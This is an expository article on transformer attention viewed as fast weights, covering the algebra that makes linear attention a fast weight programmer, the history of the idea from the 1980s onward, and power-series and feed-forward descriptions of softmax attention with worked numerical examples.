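# Attention as input-dependent connectivity and the fast-weight view of transformers

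## Fixed weights and weights computed at run time

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often a text, and nearly all current language models are transformers. Its characteristic operation is attention, which carries information from one position in the sequence to another. In older kinds of network, the strength of each connection is usually set during training and fixed afterwards. An attention layer computes the strengths of its connections from the text the model is processing, so they differ from one text to another. Some researchers therefore describe attention as a system of "fast weights", an idea from the neural network research of the 1980s. Computing the strengths at run time also makes it harder for researchers to explain a trained model's behaviour by examining its parameters, because the strengths are not among them.

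### Stored connections

A feed-forward network consists of layers of units, each holding a number called its activation. A unit multiplies each activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weight from unit j to unit i is the entry W_ij in a table. Training fills in the table, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each reducing the error on some examples. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) observes that after training the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary with the input. If an input leaves unit j at zero, nothing passes along the connection, but its strength is still W_ij. Anyone with the table can therefore read the strength of every connection without running the network.

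Conventional recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in, also keep their weights fixed at test time. Irie and Gershman (2025) note in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that only the state vector changes at test time, so it has to hold all of the network's short-term memory.

### What an attention head computes

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns the token at position i into a vector x_i. Every layer then reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic study on reverse-engineering very small transformers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small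 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. The feed-forward layers treat each position separately, with stored weights of the ordinary kind. The attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel, and each head has four matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, all of which training sets. The head begins by computing three vectors at every position:

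q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

These are the query, the key and the value. The dot product q_i · k_j is the attention score of position i for position j, and it is large when the query at i and the key at j point the same way. The head then turns the scores into mixing weights:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over the positions l from 1 to i, since a model that predicts the next token may not use text that comes later. The function is the softmax. It converts any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and it exaggerates differences, so that a score slightly above the rest takes much more than an equal share. The whole matrix A is the head's attention pattern. Finally the head averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more multiplication, to the residual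 stream at position i:

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

Like a stored weight in a feed-forward network, A_ij multiplies a signal as it passes from one place to another. The model computes the entries of A from the input at run time instead of storing them in its file.

### The same parameters on different sequences

Suppose an attention head uses two-dimensional vectors, W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix, and scores are not divided by √d. The two tokens are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), so the score between two positions is 1 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise. The last of three positions supplies the query. W_V and W_O are also identity matrices, so the output is the weighted average of the tokens.

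| Sequence | Scores from position 3 | Weights into position 3 | Output at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a | 1, 0, 1 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | (0.84, 0.16) |
| b, a, a | 0, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | (0.84, 0.16) |
| b, b, a | 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | (0.58, 0.42) |

In the first row, each a has an attention weight of e / (e + 1 + e) = 0.42, and the b has 1 / (e + 1 + e) = 0.16. The connection from position 1 to position 3 falls from 0.42 in the first row to 0.16 in the second, although every parameter is the same.

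The output in those two rows is also the same, because the larger weight has followed the token a from position 1 to position 2. Suppose instead that a layer had stored the weights 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 once and for all. On b, a, a it would produce (0.58, 0.42), since it would go on giving 0.42 to position 1 whatever stood there. The stored weights belong to places, whereas the head's weights depend on what the places contain. (A head this bare cannot tell one order of the earlier tokens from another. Working transformers supply the order separately, by adding information about position to the vectors or to the scores.)

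In the third row, position 2 holds b and position 3 holds a, as in the first row, and the score between them is still 0. But the weight from position 2 to position 3 has risen from 0.16 to 0.21, because position 1 now has a lower score and the weights must sum to one. So the weight between two tokens also depends on other tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues note in an aside that, strictly, the attention pattern is a function of every token from the start of the text up to the destination.

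Unlike the attention weights, the scores in this head do not change with context. W_Q and W_K alone determine that a scores 1 with a and 0 with b. In a deep model, the vectors that enter a head already contain information about the surrounding text, so the scores also depend on context, but the rule for computing a score from two vectors remains fixed.

### The effective connection

A single number does not describe the connection between two positions completely, since what passes along it is a vector and a layer has many heads. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that it comes to the same thing to cut that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its own block and add everything up. The heads of a layer are therefore independent and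 additive. In their notation one head computes

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

where x now stands for the vectors at all positions together. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, expresses that the two factors act on different things: A mixes positions, and W_O W_V acts in the same way on the vector at each position.

Summing over heads gives the effective connection from position j to position i in one layer, on one input:

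C_ij = Σ_h A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h

where h labels the heads. C_ij is a matrix with as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, and multiplying x_j by it gives exactly what the layer carries from j to i. For the toy head above, C_31 is 0.42 times the identity on the sequence a, b, a and 0.16 times the identity on b, a, a.

The matrices W_O^h W_V^h in this sum are products of fixed parameters, and only the coefficients A^h_ij depend on the input. In a layer with twelve heads, every connection between two positions, on any text, is therefore a weighted sum of the same twelve matrices. If a layer has one head, the input can only make a connection stronger or weaker, but with several heads it can also change what kind of information the connection carries, by changing the relative weights of the matrices. Each head also operates on only a small subspace of a large model's residual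 stream, for which Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes.

The softmax imposes a further constraint. Each head's coefficients into position i add up to one, so summing C_ij over all source positions j gives Σ_h W_O^h W_V^h, which does not depend on the input. The input determines only how each head divides its part of this total among the sources. This still leaves a good deal of freedom, since a head can put nearly all of its weight on one token out of thousands, but some of what a layer can do is already fixed when training ends.

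The formula for C_ij omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each layer in most transformers. Elhage and colleagues also omit it, because all of it except a variable scaling factor can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. That factor depends on the input, so it is a second, much simpler source of variation in a real model's connections.

### Contexts of any length

The sizes of the four matrices do not depend on the number of positions. With a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a head of width 64, each matrix has 32,768 entries, so the head has 131,072 parameters. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the head computes 500,500 mixing weights, one for each position paired with itself or an earlier one. On 2,000 tokens, it computes just over two million with the same parameters, because it applies the same rule to every pair of vectors.

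A layer with one stored weight per pair of positions could not handle longer inputs in this way. Each additional token would need a new row of parameters, and training on texts of at most 4,000 tokens would not set the weights for position 5,000.

Memory and computation limit a transformer's context. The model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and Irie and Gershman point out that this memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation grows with its square. Developers therefore set a maximum length in advance, called the context window, and the model cannot use tokens that fall outside it. A head trained on short texts may also fail to produce useful weights on long ones, even though the shape of its matrices does not depend on the length of the text.

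### Slow weights and fast weights

The parameters W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are slow weights. Training sets them over many sequences, and they do not change while the model runs. A network computes fast weights from its current input and discards them afterwards. Irie and Gershman explain that the two names refer to timescale, since fast weights can change at every step of a sequence.

Whether an entry of A should be called a weight is debatable, because the model computes it in the forward pass, as it computes any activation. One could describe the whole head as some activations multiplying others. Irie and Gershman recall that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in the 1943 paper that founded the study of artificial neural networks, already considered "alterable synapses" and proposed replacing them with loops of fixed connections, which could potentially simulate their effect. If that is right,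 the difference between a changing weight and an activation is partly a matter of description. The fast-weight description is useful when it makes something easier to see than the other description does, and several researchers in the 1980s thought that it did.

The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg argued in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981) that the brain theory of his day could not express relations between active cells, for instance that two of them represent parts of the same object. In that theory, cells stood for features and were either active or not. If the cells for "red", "green", "square" and "circle" are all active, nothing in the activity shows which colour goes with which shape. He proposed synaptic modulation, in which synapses switch quickly between a conducting and a non-conducting state under the control of correlations between the cells' signals.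 According to Schlag and colleagues, the effective weight in his scheme is the product of a slow weight that does not depend on context and a fast one that does.

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, published a related proposal in 1982 under the name "dynamic connections". *Rochester Connectionist Papers*, an annotated bibliography (Feldman, Ballard and colleagues, 1985), lists that article as the basic reference for changes in short- and long-term memory and for "dynamic links", but notes that it is full of misprints. *Dynamic Connections in Neural Networks*, the correction notice (Feldman, 1983), reprints the state tables for these connections, in which end units and intermediate units pass between states such as idle, low, high and blocked. In both men's work, the network already has the possible connections, and the current situation determines which are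 in use.

Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut turned the idea into a learning experiment in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They observed that network models usually kept temporary memories in the activations of units, even where quickly changing weights seemed more natural. They gave every connection a slow weight and a fast weight, and used the sum as the effective weight. The slow weight held long-term knowledge. The fast weight learned at a different rate and lost one per cent of its value after every update, so it reflected only the recent past. Because the two weights are added, they receive the same error signal, and they behave differently only because of their learning settings and the decay.

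Hinton and Plaut's network first learned 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns, in 1,300 passes through the set. It then learned five new pairs with no rehearsal of the old ones, which damaged the old knowledge. When they retrained it on some of the original pairs, the pairs they had left out improved almost as much in the early passes, even when they retrained only ten of the hundred. Each association is spread over many connections, so relearning some of them moves all the weights back towards their earlier values. In this experiment the fast weights produced that change by temporarily cancelling the damage, and knowledge of the five new pairs would return as the fast weights decayed. The effect depends partly on how the inputs are coded. The experiment used activities between 0 and 1, which make random patterns overlap, so the benefit carries over between them. If the activities averaged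 zero, the effect would shrink as the patterns grew longer.

These fast weights change by gradient descent on an error, so somebody must supply the right answers before they can adapt, whereas an attention head needs only the text. Schlag and colleagues date the missing step to 1991, when a network first learned by gradient descent to compute quick changes to fast weights, whether its own or another network's. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a slowly learning network that produces weight changes for a second one. The idea remained marginal for a long time. In 2016 Ba, Hinton and colleagues still wrote, in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, that research had until recently been largely restricted to two types of variable, activities and slowly learned weights.

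The first researchers to study fast weights wanted to know what a network could gain from connections that depend on its input. Transformers have such connections in every attention layer, so people who want to understand or check these models now have to work out what those connections do. Elhage and colleagues liken this task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The stored weights contain a fixed rule for computing a head's attention scores, which they call the QK circuit, and a fixed map for what the head moves, which they call the OV circuit. But the pattern that joins positions in a particular text is computed only at run time, which leaves open how much we can learn about how the model works from its stored weights.

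## The proof that linear attention is a fast weight programmer

In a fast weight programmer, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 system, a network with slow weights writes the fast weights of another network. Linear attention, which in its simplest form is attention without the softmax, computes the same function as a plain version of that system. The proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra and involves no approximation, but linear attention matches the original 1991 system less closely than it matches the plain version.

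### Schmidhuber's two networks

Both networks in Schmidhuber's system are feed-forward, so the fast network's weights are its only memory of earlier inputs. At each time step, the fast network uses its current weights to compute an output from an input x_t. The slow network then produces a change for each weight, so the fast network may respond differently to the same input later.

Schmidhuber considered two ways for the slow network to specify the changes. It can have one output unit for each fast weight, but then it needs as many outputs as the fast network has weights. Alternatively, it can have one output unit for each unit where a fast connection begins, and one for each unit where a fast connection ends. He called these groups FROM and TO. The change to the connection from unit a to unit b is then the product of two outputs:

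Δw_ab = s_a s_b

Suppose the fast network has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and so 10,000 weights. The slow network would need 10,000 output units to have one per weight, but FROM and TO together need only 200. With FROM and TO, however, the slow network cannot choose the 10,000 weight changes independently, because 200 numbers determine them all.

The table of these products is an outer product. The outer product v kᵀ of two column vectors v and k is the matrix whose entry in row r and column c is v_r k_c. (The dot product kᵀv is a single number.) The rule resembles Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together.

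Training compares the fast network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts only the slow weights, so it needs no target values for the fast weights. Every operation between the slow network's outputs and the error is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the effect of each slow weight on the error, including errors many time steps after the fast weights change.

Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two small experiments. In one, the system saw a stream of events A, B and C, and had to switch its output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A. The fast network had three inputs and one output, so it had three weights. The system learned the task within 300 time steps with one output unit per weight, and within 800 with FROM and TO units. Afterwards, activating the input for B showed whether an A had occurred since the last B, so that input acted as the address of a stored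 variable.

In the other experiment, a driver parks in one of three slots, notices the slot's name for a single time step and must recall it later despite random distractions. The system learned the task within 6,000 steps, but Schmidhuber reports this result only for the design with one output unit per weight. The paper's evidence for outer products therefore comes from a network with three fast weights.

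In *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber (1992) presented the same class of system as an alternative to recurrent networks. One advantage he saw was that a single weight might store what would otherwise occupy a whole unit. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* that a recurrent network with d units has d numbers in its short-term memory, while a fast weight matrix of the same width has d².

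Schlag and colleagues write the outer-product version in modern notation. With S_t for the matrix of fast weights, it is

a_t = W_a x_t,  b_t = W_b x_t

S_t = σ(S_{t−1} + a_t b_tᵀ)

y_t = S_t x_t

W_a and W_b are the slow weights, and σ is an activation function that acts on each entry of the matrix.

### Removing the softmax

Now take a single attention head at position t. The derivation leaves out W_O, which acts only afterwards, and the division by √d, which W_Q can absorb. Put the keys so far side by side as the columns of a matrix K_t = [k_1, …, k_t], and the values likewise in V_t. The product K_tᵀ q_t is then the list of the t attention scores, and the head's output is

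y_t = V_t softmax(K_tᵀ q_t)

Without the softmax, the head uses the raw scores as its mixing weights:

y_t = V_t (K_tᵀ q_t)

This is a plain product of matrices, with the query as a matrix of one column. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move:

y_t = (V_t K_tᵀ) q_t

The softmax would block this step. It acts on the scores, and there are no scores until the query has multiplied the keys.

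The matrix in brackets no longer contains the query. Multiplying it out column by column gives a sum of outer products, one for each position:

V_t K_tᵀ = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ

This sum is the state S_t. At each new token it gains one term, so the head can compute it from its predecessor, starting from a matrix of zeros:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

These are the equations of the fast weight programmer, with σ as the identity and q_t instead of x_t as the input to the fast network. W_K and W_V belong to the slow network and write the fast weights. The fast network is one linear layer whose weight matrix is S_t. The key corresponds to Schmidhuber's FROM vector and the value to his TO vector. Irie and Schmidhuber note that "key" and "value" have since replaced the older names.

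The identity holds for every sequence and every setting of the slow weights, trained or untrained, though on a computer the two calculations can differ by rounding errors. The derivation assumes that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in a language model, because S_t contains only those positions. A layer with several heads has one state per head, and the rest of the transformer is unchanged.

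The two calculations need very different amounts of memory. With keys and values of 64 entries, the attention form stores 128 numbers per token, while the state has 4,096 entries however long the text is. The attention form therefore stores more after 32 tokens. Irie and Gershman remark that it may seem puzzling that this growing store can do no more than the fixed one. Without the softmax, the stored keys and values affect the output only through the sum of their outer products, which is the state. Suppose one text contributes the key (1, 0) with the value (2, 1), and another contributes the same key twice, with the values (2, 0) and (0, 1). Both produce the same state, so any later query gives the same output for both, even if the head has kept every vector.

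### Two stored pairs

A small case shows both calculations. Let a head have seen two tokens with these keys and values:

k_1 = (1, 0), v_1 = (2, 1)

k_2 = (0, 1), v_2 = (0, 3)

Writing a matrix as a list of its rows, the outer products are

v_1 k_1ᵀ = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

v_2 k_2ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

and the state is their sum, S_2 = [[2, 0], [1, 3]].

Let the query be q = (0.5, 0.5). In the attention form, its score with each key is 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (1, 2). In the fast-weight form, the first row of the state gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, and the second gives 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. The output is again (1, 2), but this calculation used no individual key or value.

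The query (1, 0) retrieves (2, 1), which is exactly the first value. The second value contributes nothing because the two keys are at right angles, which gives the query a score of zero with the second key. If the keys overlapped, the result would also include some of the second value. This interference limits how many pairs a state can store without error.

Doubling the first query to (1, 1) doubles the output to (2, 4). No average of the two values can give this result, since neither has a second entry above 3. Unlike softmax weights, raw scores need not add up to one and can be negative, in which case the head subtracts a value.

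### The feature map and the normaliser

*Transformers are RNNs*, by Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), restores proper averaging while keeping the freedom to move the brackets. Its starting point is a more general formula for attention, in which any non-negative measure of similarity between a query and a key can replace the softmax's exponential:

y_t = Σ_j sim(q_t, k_j) v_j / Σ_j sim(q_t, k_j)

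The sums run over positions j from 1 to t. We can move the brackets if the similarity is a dot product of two vectors, one computed only from the query and one only from the key. So the paper sets sim(q, k) = φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ is a feature map, a fixed function that turns a vector into another, possibly longer, one. For example, the squared dot product has this form. For two-dimensional vectors, φ(x) = (x_1², x_1x_2, x_2x_1, x_2²) gives φ(q)ᵀφ(k) = (qᵀk)².

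The query's features are the same in every term of both sums and can come outside. The sums that remain are a matrix and a vector, and the head can update both at each token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ

z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)

y_t = S_t φ(q_t) / (z_tᵀ φ(q_t))

The vector z_t is the normaliser. Its dot product with the query's features is the sum of all the similarities, so dividing by it makes the mixing weights add up to one. (Katharopoulos and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their state is the transpose of this one.)

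For their experiments they chose φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, applied to each entry. It returns x + 1 for positive x and eˣ otherwise, so every feature is positive and no similarity can be negative. They preferred it to the simpler function that sets negative entries to zero, because that function has zero slope for negative entries and so passes no gradient through them during training.

With this map, the keys in the example become φ(k_1) = (2, 1) and φ(k_2) = (1, 2). The state is [[4, 2], [5, 7]] and the normaliser is (3, 3). The query (1, 0) has the features (2, 1), so S_2 φ(q) is (10, 17) and the denominator is 9. The output is about (1.11, 1.89). The attention form gives the same vector, since the similarities are 5 and 4 and the output is therefore 5/9 of the first value plus 4/9 of the second.

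However, the feature map makes retrieval much less precise. Without it, the same query returned only the first value. The map makes every entry positive, so the keys are no longer at right angles and the head mixes the two values almost equally. In a trained model the slow weights can adapt to the map, but no two mapped keys can have a similarity of exactly zero.

The recurrent form requires the same amount of computation for each new token, however many came before. Katharopoulos and colleagues report generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, with results similar to those of ordinary transformers in image generation and speech recognition. Irie and Gershman, reviewing later work, conclude that the original linear transformer largely lags behind ordinary transformers in practice.

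### Where the equivalence is loose

Schlag and colleagues claim that linear transformers are formally equivalent to the fast weight controllers of the early 1990s, "apart from normalisation". The older system has no normaliser, but adding one changes it only slightly. If every value had an extra entry fixed at 1, the state would have an extra row equal to z_t. The head would write and read this larger matrix by the ordinary rules, and the only new operation would be a division at the end. Irie and Gershman add that several later models work without normalisation, and call the basic fast weight programmer an "unnormalized linear transformer".

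The activation function σ makes a larger difference. In his experiments of 1991, Schmidhuber used a logistic function that kept every fast weight between 0 and 1:

w_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−T (w_{t−1} + Δw_t − 0.5)))

With his setting of T = 10 and no new change from the slow network, a weight of 0 becomes about 0.007 and a weight of 1 becomes about 0.993, so each fast weight behaves rather like a switch that stays where it was last put. If the slow network adds 1 to a weight that is already 1, the weight remains close to 1, whereas the corresponding entry in linear attention would rise to 2.

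This function also prevents the derivation from being reversed. After two steps the fast weights would be σ(σ(S_0 + v_1 k_1ᵀ) + v_2 k_2ᵀ), which is not a sum with one term for each position, so no attention pattern corresponds to it. The proof therefore covers the case where σ is the identity. Schmidhuber's general formula includes that case because it allows any differentiable update, but the networks he trained did not use the identity. Irie and Schmidhuber restate the system with the activation function on the output instead of the update, and say in a footnote that they moved it for teaching purposes.

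The query projection is a smaller change. Schmidhuber's fast network takes x_t directly as input, whereas an attention head first computes q_t = W_Q x_t. Irie and Schmidhuber list this projection among the improvements to fast weight programmers that came from transformers. One can also treat W_Q as a fixed first layer of the fast network, since y_t = S_t W_Q x_t.

The order of reading and writing differs too. The fast network of 1991 computes its output before the slow network updates the fast weights, so it uses S_{t−1}, whereas linear attention uses S_t. The outputs differ by v_t (k_tᵀ q_t), which is what position t receives by attending to itself.

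The older idea is broader in other respects. Irie and Gershman define a fast weight programmer as any system in which one network (the slow network) changes the weights of another (the fast network) in response to a sequence of inputs. Either network may have many layers, and the update need not be an outer product. Linear attention is the case where both networks have one layer and the updates are purely additive.

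### Earlier versions of the proof

Ba and colleagues had already published the central step in 2016, for a recurrent network with a fast weight matrix. At each step their network multiplies the matrix by a decay rate λ and adds the outer product of its current hidden state h_t with itself:

S_t = λ S_{t−1} + η h_t h_tᵀ

where η is a learning rate. When the matrix multiplies a later hidden state h, the result is

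S_t h = η Σ_j λ^{t−j} h_j (h_jᵀ h)

The bracket is the dot product of a past hidden state and the current one. Ba and colleagues concluded that the matrix is "exactly equivalent" to attending to past hidden states in proportion to these dot products, with less weight on older states. At their usual decay rate of 0.95, a state from 20 steps ago has about 36 per cent of its original weight. Their network uses one vector as key, value and query, and has no softmax.

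They used the identity in the opposite direction from Katharopoulos and colleagues. They began with a fast weight matrix and replaced it in their simulations with comparisons to stored vectors, which takes less computation when a sequence has fewer steps than the hidden state has dimensions. This also let them train on many sequences together without keeping a separate matrix for each one. Katharopoulos and colleagues began with attention and replaced the stored vectors with a matrix because they wanted to process sequences with many more steps than the vectors have dimensions.

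Irie and Gershman trace the algebra back further, to a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and colleagues about the perceptron, an early learning machine. The weights of a trained perceptron are a weighted sum of the training examples. It can therefore classify a new input either by using those weights or by comparing the input with each stored example and adding up the results. In linear attention, S_t corresponds to the perceptron's weights, and attending over positions corresponds to comparing the input with stored examples.

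Schlag and colleagues credit earlier derivations to Ba and colleagues and to Katharopoulos and colleagues. Their own contribution was to identify linear transformers with the controllers of 1991 and 1992 and to treat the state as an associative memory, which returns a value when given its key. From this they derived a limit on the memory's capacity. They also proposed a new feature map and an update based on the delta rule, which corrects what the memory already returns for a key. Schmidhuber is a co-author of the paper, so its account of who came first is partly about his own work. A reader can check the algebra in a few minutes without relying on that account.

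### The pattern and the state

The phrase "dynamic weights" can refer to either of two objects in this derivation. One is the attention pattern A, which connects positions in the text. The other is the state S_t, which connects the dimensions of the keys to the dimensions of the values. Without a feature map, both come from the same sum:

y_t = Σ_j v_j (k_jᵀ q_t) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_t

The bracket in the middle expression is a single number, the mixing weight A_tj, and the bracket in the expression on the right is the matrix S_t.

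| | Row t of the pattern A | State S_t |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | Position t with positions 1 to t | Key dimensions with value dimensions |
| Vectors that determine it | The query at t and the keys up to t | The keys and values up to t |
| Number of entries | t | Key width × value width |
| Use at the next token | None | The head adds one outer product to it |
| In the two-pair example | (0.5, 0.5) | [[2, 0], [1, 3]] |

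The pattern and the state leave out different information. The pattern does not depend on the values, so it shows where a head is reading but not what the head will carry. Because the state is built without the query, it determines the answer to any query before the head computes one. But the state does not record which positions contributed to it, or in what order. The entry 3 in the example might come from one token or from the sum of several, and a sum is the same whatever the order of its terms.

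Programs that train these models often use both groupings at once. Irie and Gershman describe a standard method that divides a text into chunks, uses the state for tokens in earlier chunks, and computes a pattern for tokens in the current chunk. With 64-token chunks, the output at token 70 is the state after token 64 applied to the query, plus a weighted sum of the last six values. The result is the same wherever the boundary between the two lies.

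The state also has a simple relation to the fixed circuits of Elhage and colleagues. Since k_j = W_K x_j and v_j = W_V x_j, the slow weights come outside the sum, and the head's contribution to the residual stream, including W_O, is

W_O S_t q_t = (W_O W_V) G_t (W_Kᵀ W_Q) x_t, where G_t = Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ

W_O W_V is the OV circuit and W_Kᵀ W_Q is the QK circuit. Everything that varies in the head's connections is in G_t, the sum of the outer products of the head's input vectors with themselves. Someone with the parameters can therefore state exactly how the head will respond to any G_t, but has to run the earlier layers to find out which G_t a text produces. A nonlinear feature map, such as elu(x) + 1, prevents this separation of parameters from input because it comes between W_K and the sum.

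### Which of them resembles a synapse

Irie and Gershman liken the state S_t, not the pattern A, to the strengths of biological synapses. A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell affects another. Similarly, an entry of S_t connects one input of a layer to an output that is active at the same moment, whereas an entry of A connects a position to an earlier one. Irie and Schmidhuber make a related point about ordinary recurrent networks, whose weights formally connect a unit at one time step to a unit at the next, although no physical synapse connects one moment to another.

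For the comparison, Irie and Gershman use a simplified model in which the firing rates of the sending cells act as both key and query. Each receiving cell's firing rate is the sum of those rates, weighted by synaptic strength. The value is the amount of calcium built up in the receiving cell. The strength of the synapse from cell i to cell j then changes in proportion to v_j k_i, so the change depends only on quantities at the synapse's two ends.

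Irie and Gershman also propose that the fast weights correspond to the density or conductance of AMPA receptors, and that the fixed map that produces the values corresponds to the density or conductance of NMDA receptors. Both kinds of receptor respond to glutamate, the chemical signal at many excitatory synapses. AMPA receptors open quickly and largely determine how strongly the receiving cell fires, while NMDA receptors largely determine how much calcium enters it.

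They have experimental evidence for this assignment. Stimulating the cells on both sides of a synapse together can change its AMPA receptors within seconds, which is in principle fast enough for working memory. NMDA receptors usually change more slowly, as the model's slow weights should. The change in AMPA receptors also depends on calcium entering the cell, just as the change in S_t depends on the value. Ba and colleagues had similarly argued that working memory lasts too long for the activity of single cells to sustain it, but changes too quickly to rely on long-term changes in synapses.

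Irie and Gershman call their proposal speculative, and it relies on important simplifications. The values in the model respond linearly to the input, but calcium does not. The model also makes the key equal to the query, whereas attention heads rely on separate matrices W_Q and W_K to look for one kind of token from a position that holds another. Finally, the evidence about receptors concerns synapses that change quickly, and it would fit many update rules besides the one in linear attention. Irie and Gershman find possible biological counterparts for several of these rules, including ones in which the fast weights decay.

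## How far the fast-weight view extends to softmax attention

Linear attention is a fast weight programmer because the head can combine the values with the keys before the query arrives. The softmax makes that impossible. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) describes softmax attention as the backbone of modern transformers, and researchers have still found ways to describe it in terms of fast weights. Some let the memory grow with the text. Others place the fast weights in the feed-forward layer that follows attention, or in the linear map that a layer's heads jointly apply between two positions. These descriptions are all exact, but they need not match the steps the model uses to compute its output.

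### Why the brackets cannot move

The softmax's division causes no difficulty, since linear attention with a normaliser also divides. The exponential is the obstacle. Before the division, the head's output is

Σ_j v_j exp(q_t · k_j)

where W_Q has absorbed the factor 1/√d. To take the query out of this sum, we would need a feature map φ with exp(q · k) = φ(q)ᵀφ(k). A raw score is a sum of products, each with one factor from the query and one from the key, so the two come apart easily. The exponential acts on the finished sum, where they are already mixed.

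Katharopoulos and colleagues state that the feature map of the exponential has infinitely many dimensions, which rules out an exact conversion to linear attention. Suppose instead that φ had only m entries. Choose n queries and n keys, and write the values exp(q_i · k_j) in an n × n table. Every row would be a combination of the same m rows, so the table's rank (the number of independent rows) would be at most m. Now let the queries be n different numbers and the keys be 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1. Row i then contains 1, exp(q_i), exp(2q_i) and so on, which are successive powers of exp(q_i). This table is a Vandermonde matrix, which has rank n because the numbers exp(q_i) all differ. So m must be at least n, and since n can be as large as we like, no finite m is enough.

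### A memory for every power

A power series shows what an infinite feature map contains:

exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

Each power is a dot product of features, like the squared dot product in the linear case. For the nth power, the features are all the products of n entries of a vector. Let φ_n(x) be the list of these products, and let Z_t be the total of the exponentials at position t. The query can then leave the sum over positions, once for each power:

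S_t^(n) = Σ_j v_j φ_n(k_j)ᵀ

y_t = (1/Z_t) Σ_n (1/n!) S_t^(n) φ_n(q_t)

Mongaras and Larson derive this form and conclude that softmax attention is a sum of infinitely many recurrent memories. The term for n = 1 is linear attention without a feature map. The term for n = 0 is the plain sum of the values, which ignores the query.

With keys and values of 64 entries, the memories have these sizes:

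| Order n | Features | Different features | Entries in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 2,080 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 45,760 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 766,480 | 1,073,741,824 |

The third column is smaller because it counts duplicates, such as x_1x_2 and x_2x_1, only once. This helps, but not enough to make high orders practical. With duplicates, the third-order state alone has as many entries as the stored keys and values of 131,072 tokens.

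The number of orders a head needs depends on the size of its scores. For a score of 1, the terms up to the third order add up to 2.67, close to the exponential's true value of 2.72. For a score of 5, the same terms add up to 39, while the true value is 148, and a sum up to the tenth order gives 146. Negative scores are harder to approximate because the terms alternate in sign. At −5, the terms up to the third order add up to −12.3, while the true value is 0.007.

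Mongaras and Larson trained language models with Meta's Llama 2 architecture, adding terms one order at a time. With terms up to the tenth order, the models nearly matched ordinary softmax attention. A tenth-order state for 64-dimensional keys would need more than 10¹⁸ columns. A model can therefore include such terms only by raising the scores to a power, which requires keeping every key.

They also varied the denominator in models of about 300 million parameters, on three text datasets. When the head's output was divided by a measure of that output's length instead of by Z_t, the loss followed that of ordinary softmax attention precisely. Replacing the denominator with a learned gate did slightly worse and made training less stable. Softmax attention's advantage over linear attention therefore seems to come more from the higher powers than from weights that add up to one.

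The t keys and t values of a text determine every state in the series, even though the series is infinite. Katharopoulos and colleagues remark that their recurrent form can represent even softmax transformers "in theory". In practice, a list of the keys and values stores the same memory in far less space, and that list can also serve as a set of fast weights.

### A network that grows with the text

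Wen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Top-k Attention*, write softmax attention as a two-layer feed-forward network with the exponential as its nonlinear function:

y_t = V_t exp(K_tᵀ q_t) / Z_t

This network takes the query as input and has one hidden unit for each token, with the key as the unit's incoming weights and the value as its outgoing weights. The slow weights, W_K and W_V, produce the weights of one more hidden unit at each new token.

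The linear example used two pairs, k_1 = (1, 0) with v_1 = (2, 1) and k_2 = (0, 1) with v_2 = (0, 3). For these pairs and the query (1, 0), the hidden units here have activations e and 1. The second layer gives e × (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (5.44, 5.72), and dividing by e + 1 gives (1.46, 1.54). If a third token arrives with key (1, 1) and value (1, 0), the network gains a unit with those weights. The first two units keep their weights, and the output for the same query becomes (1.27, 0.89).

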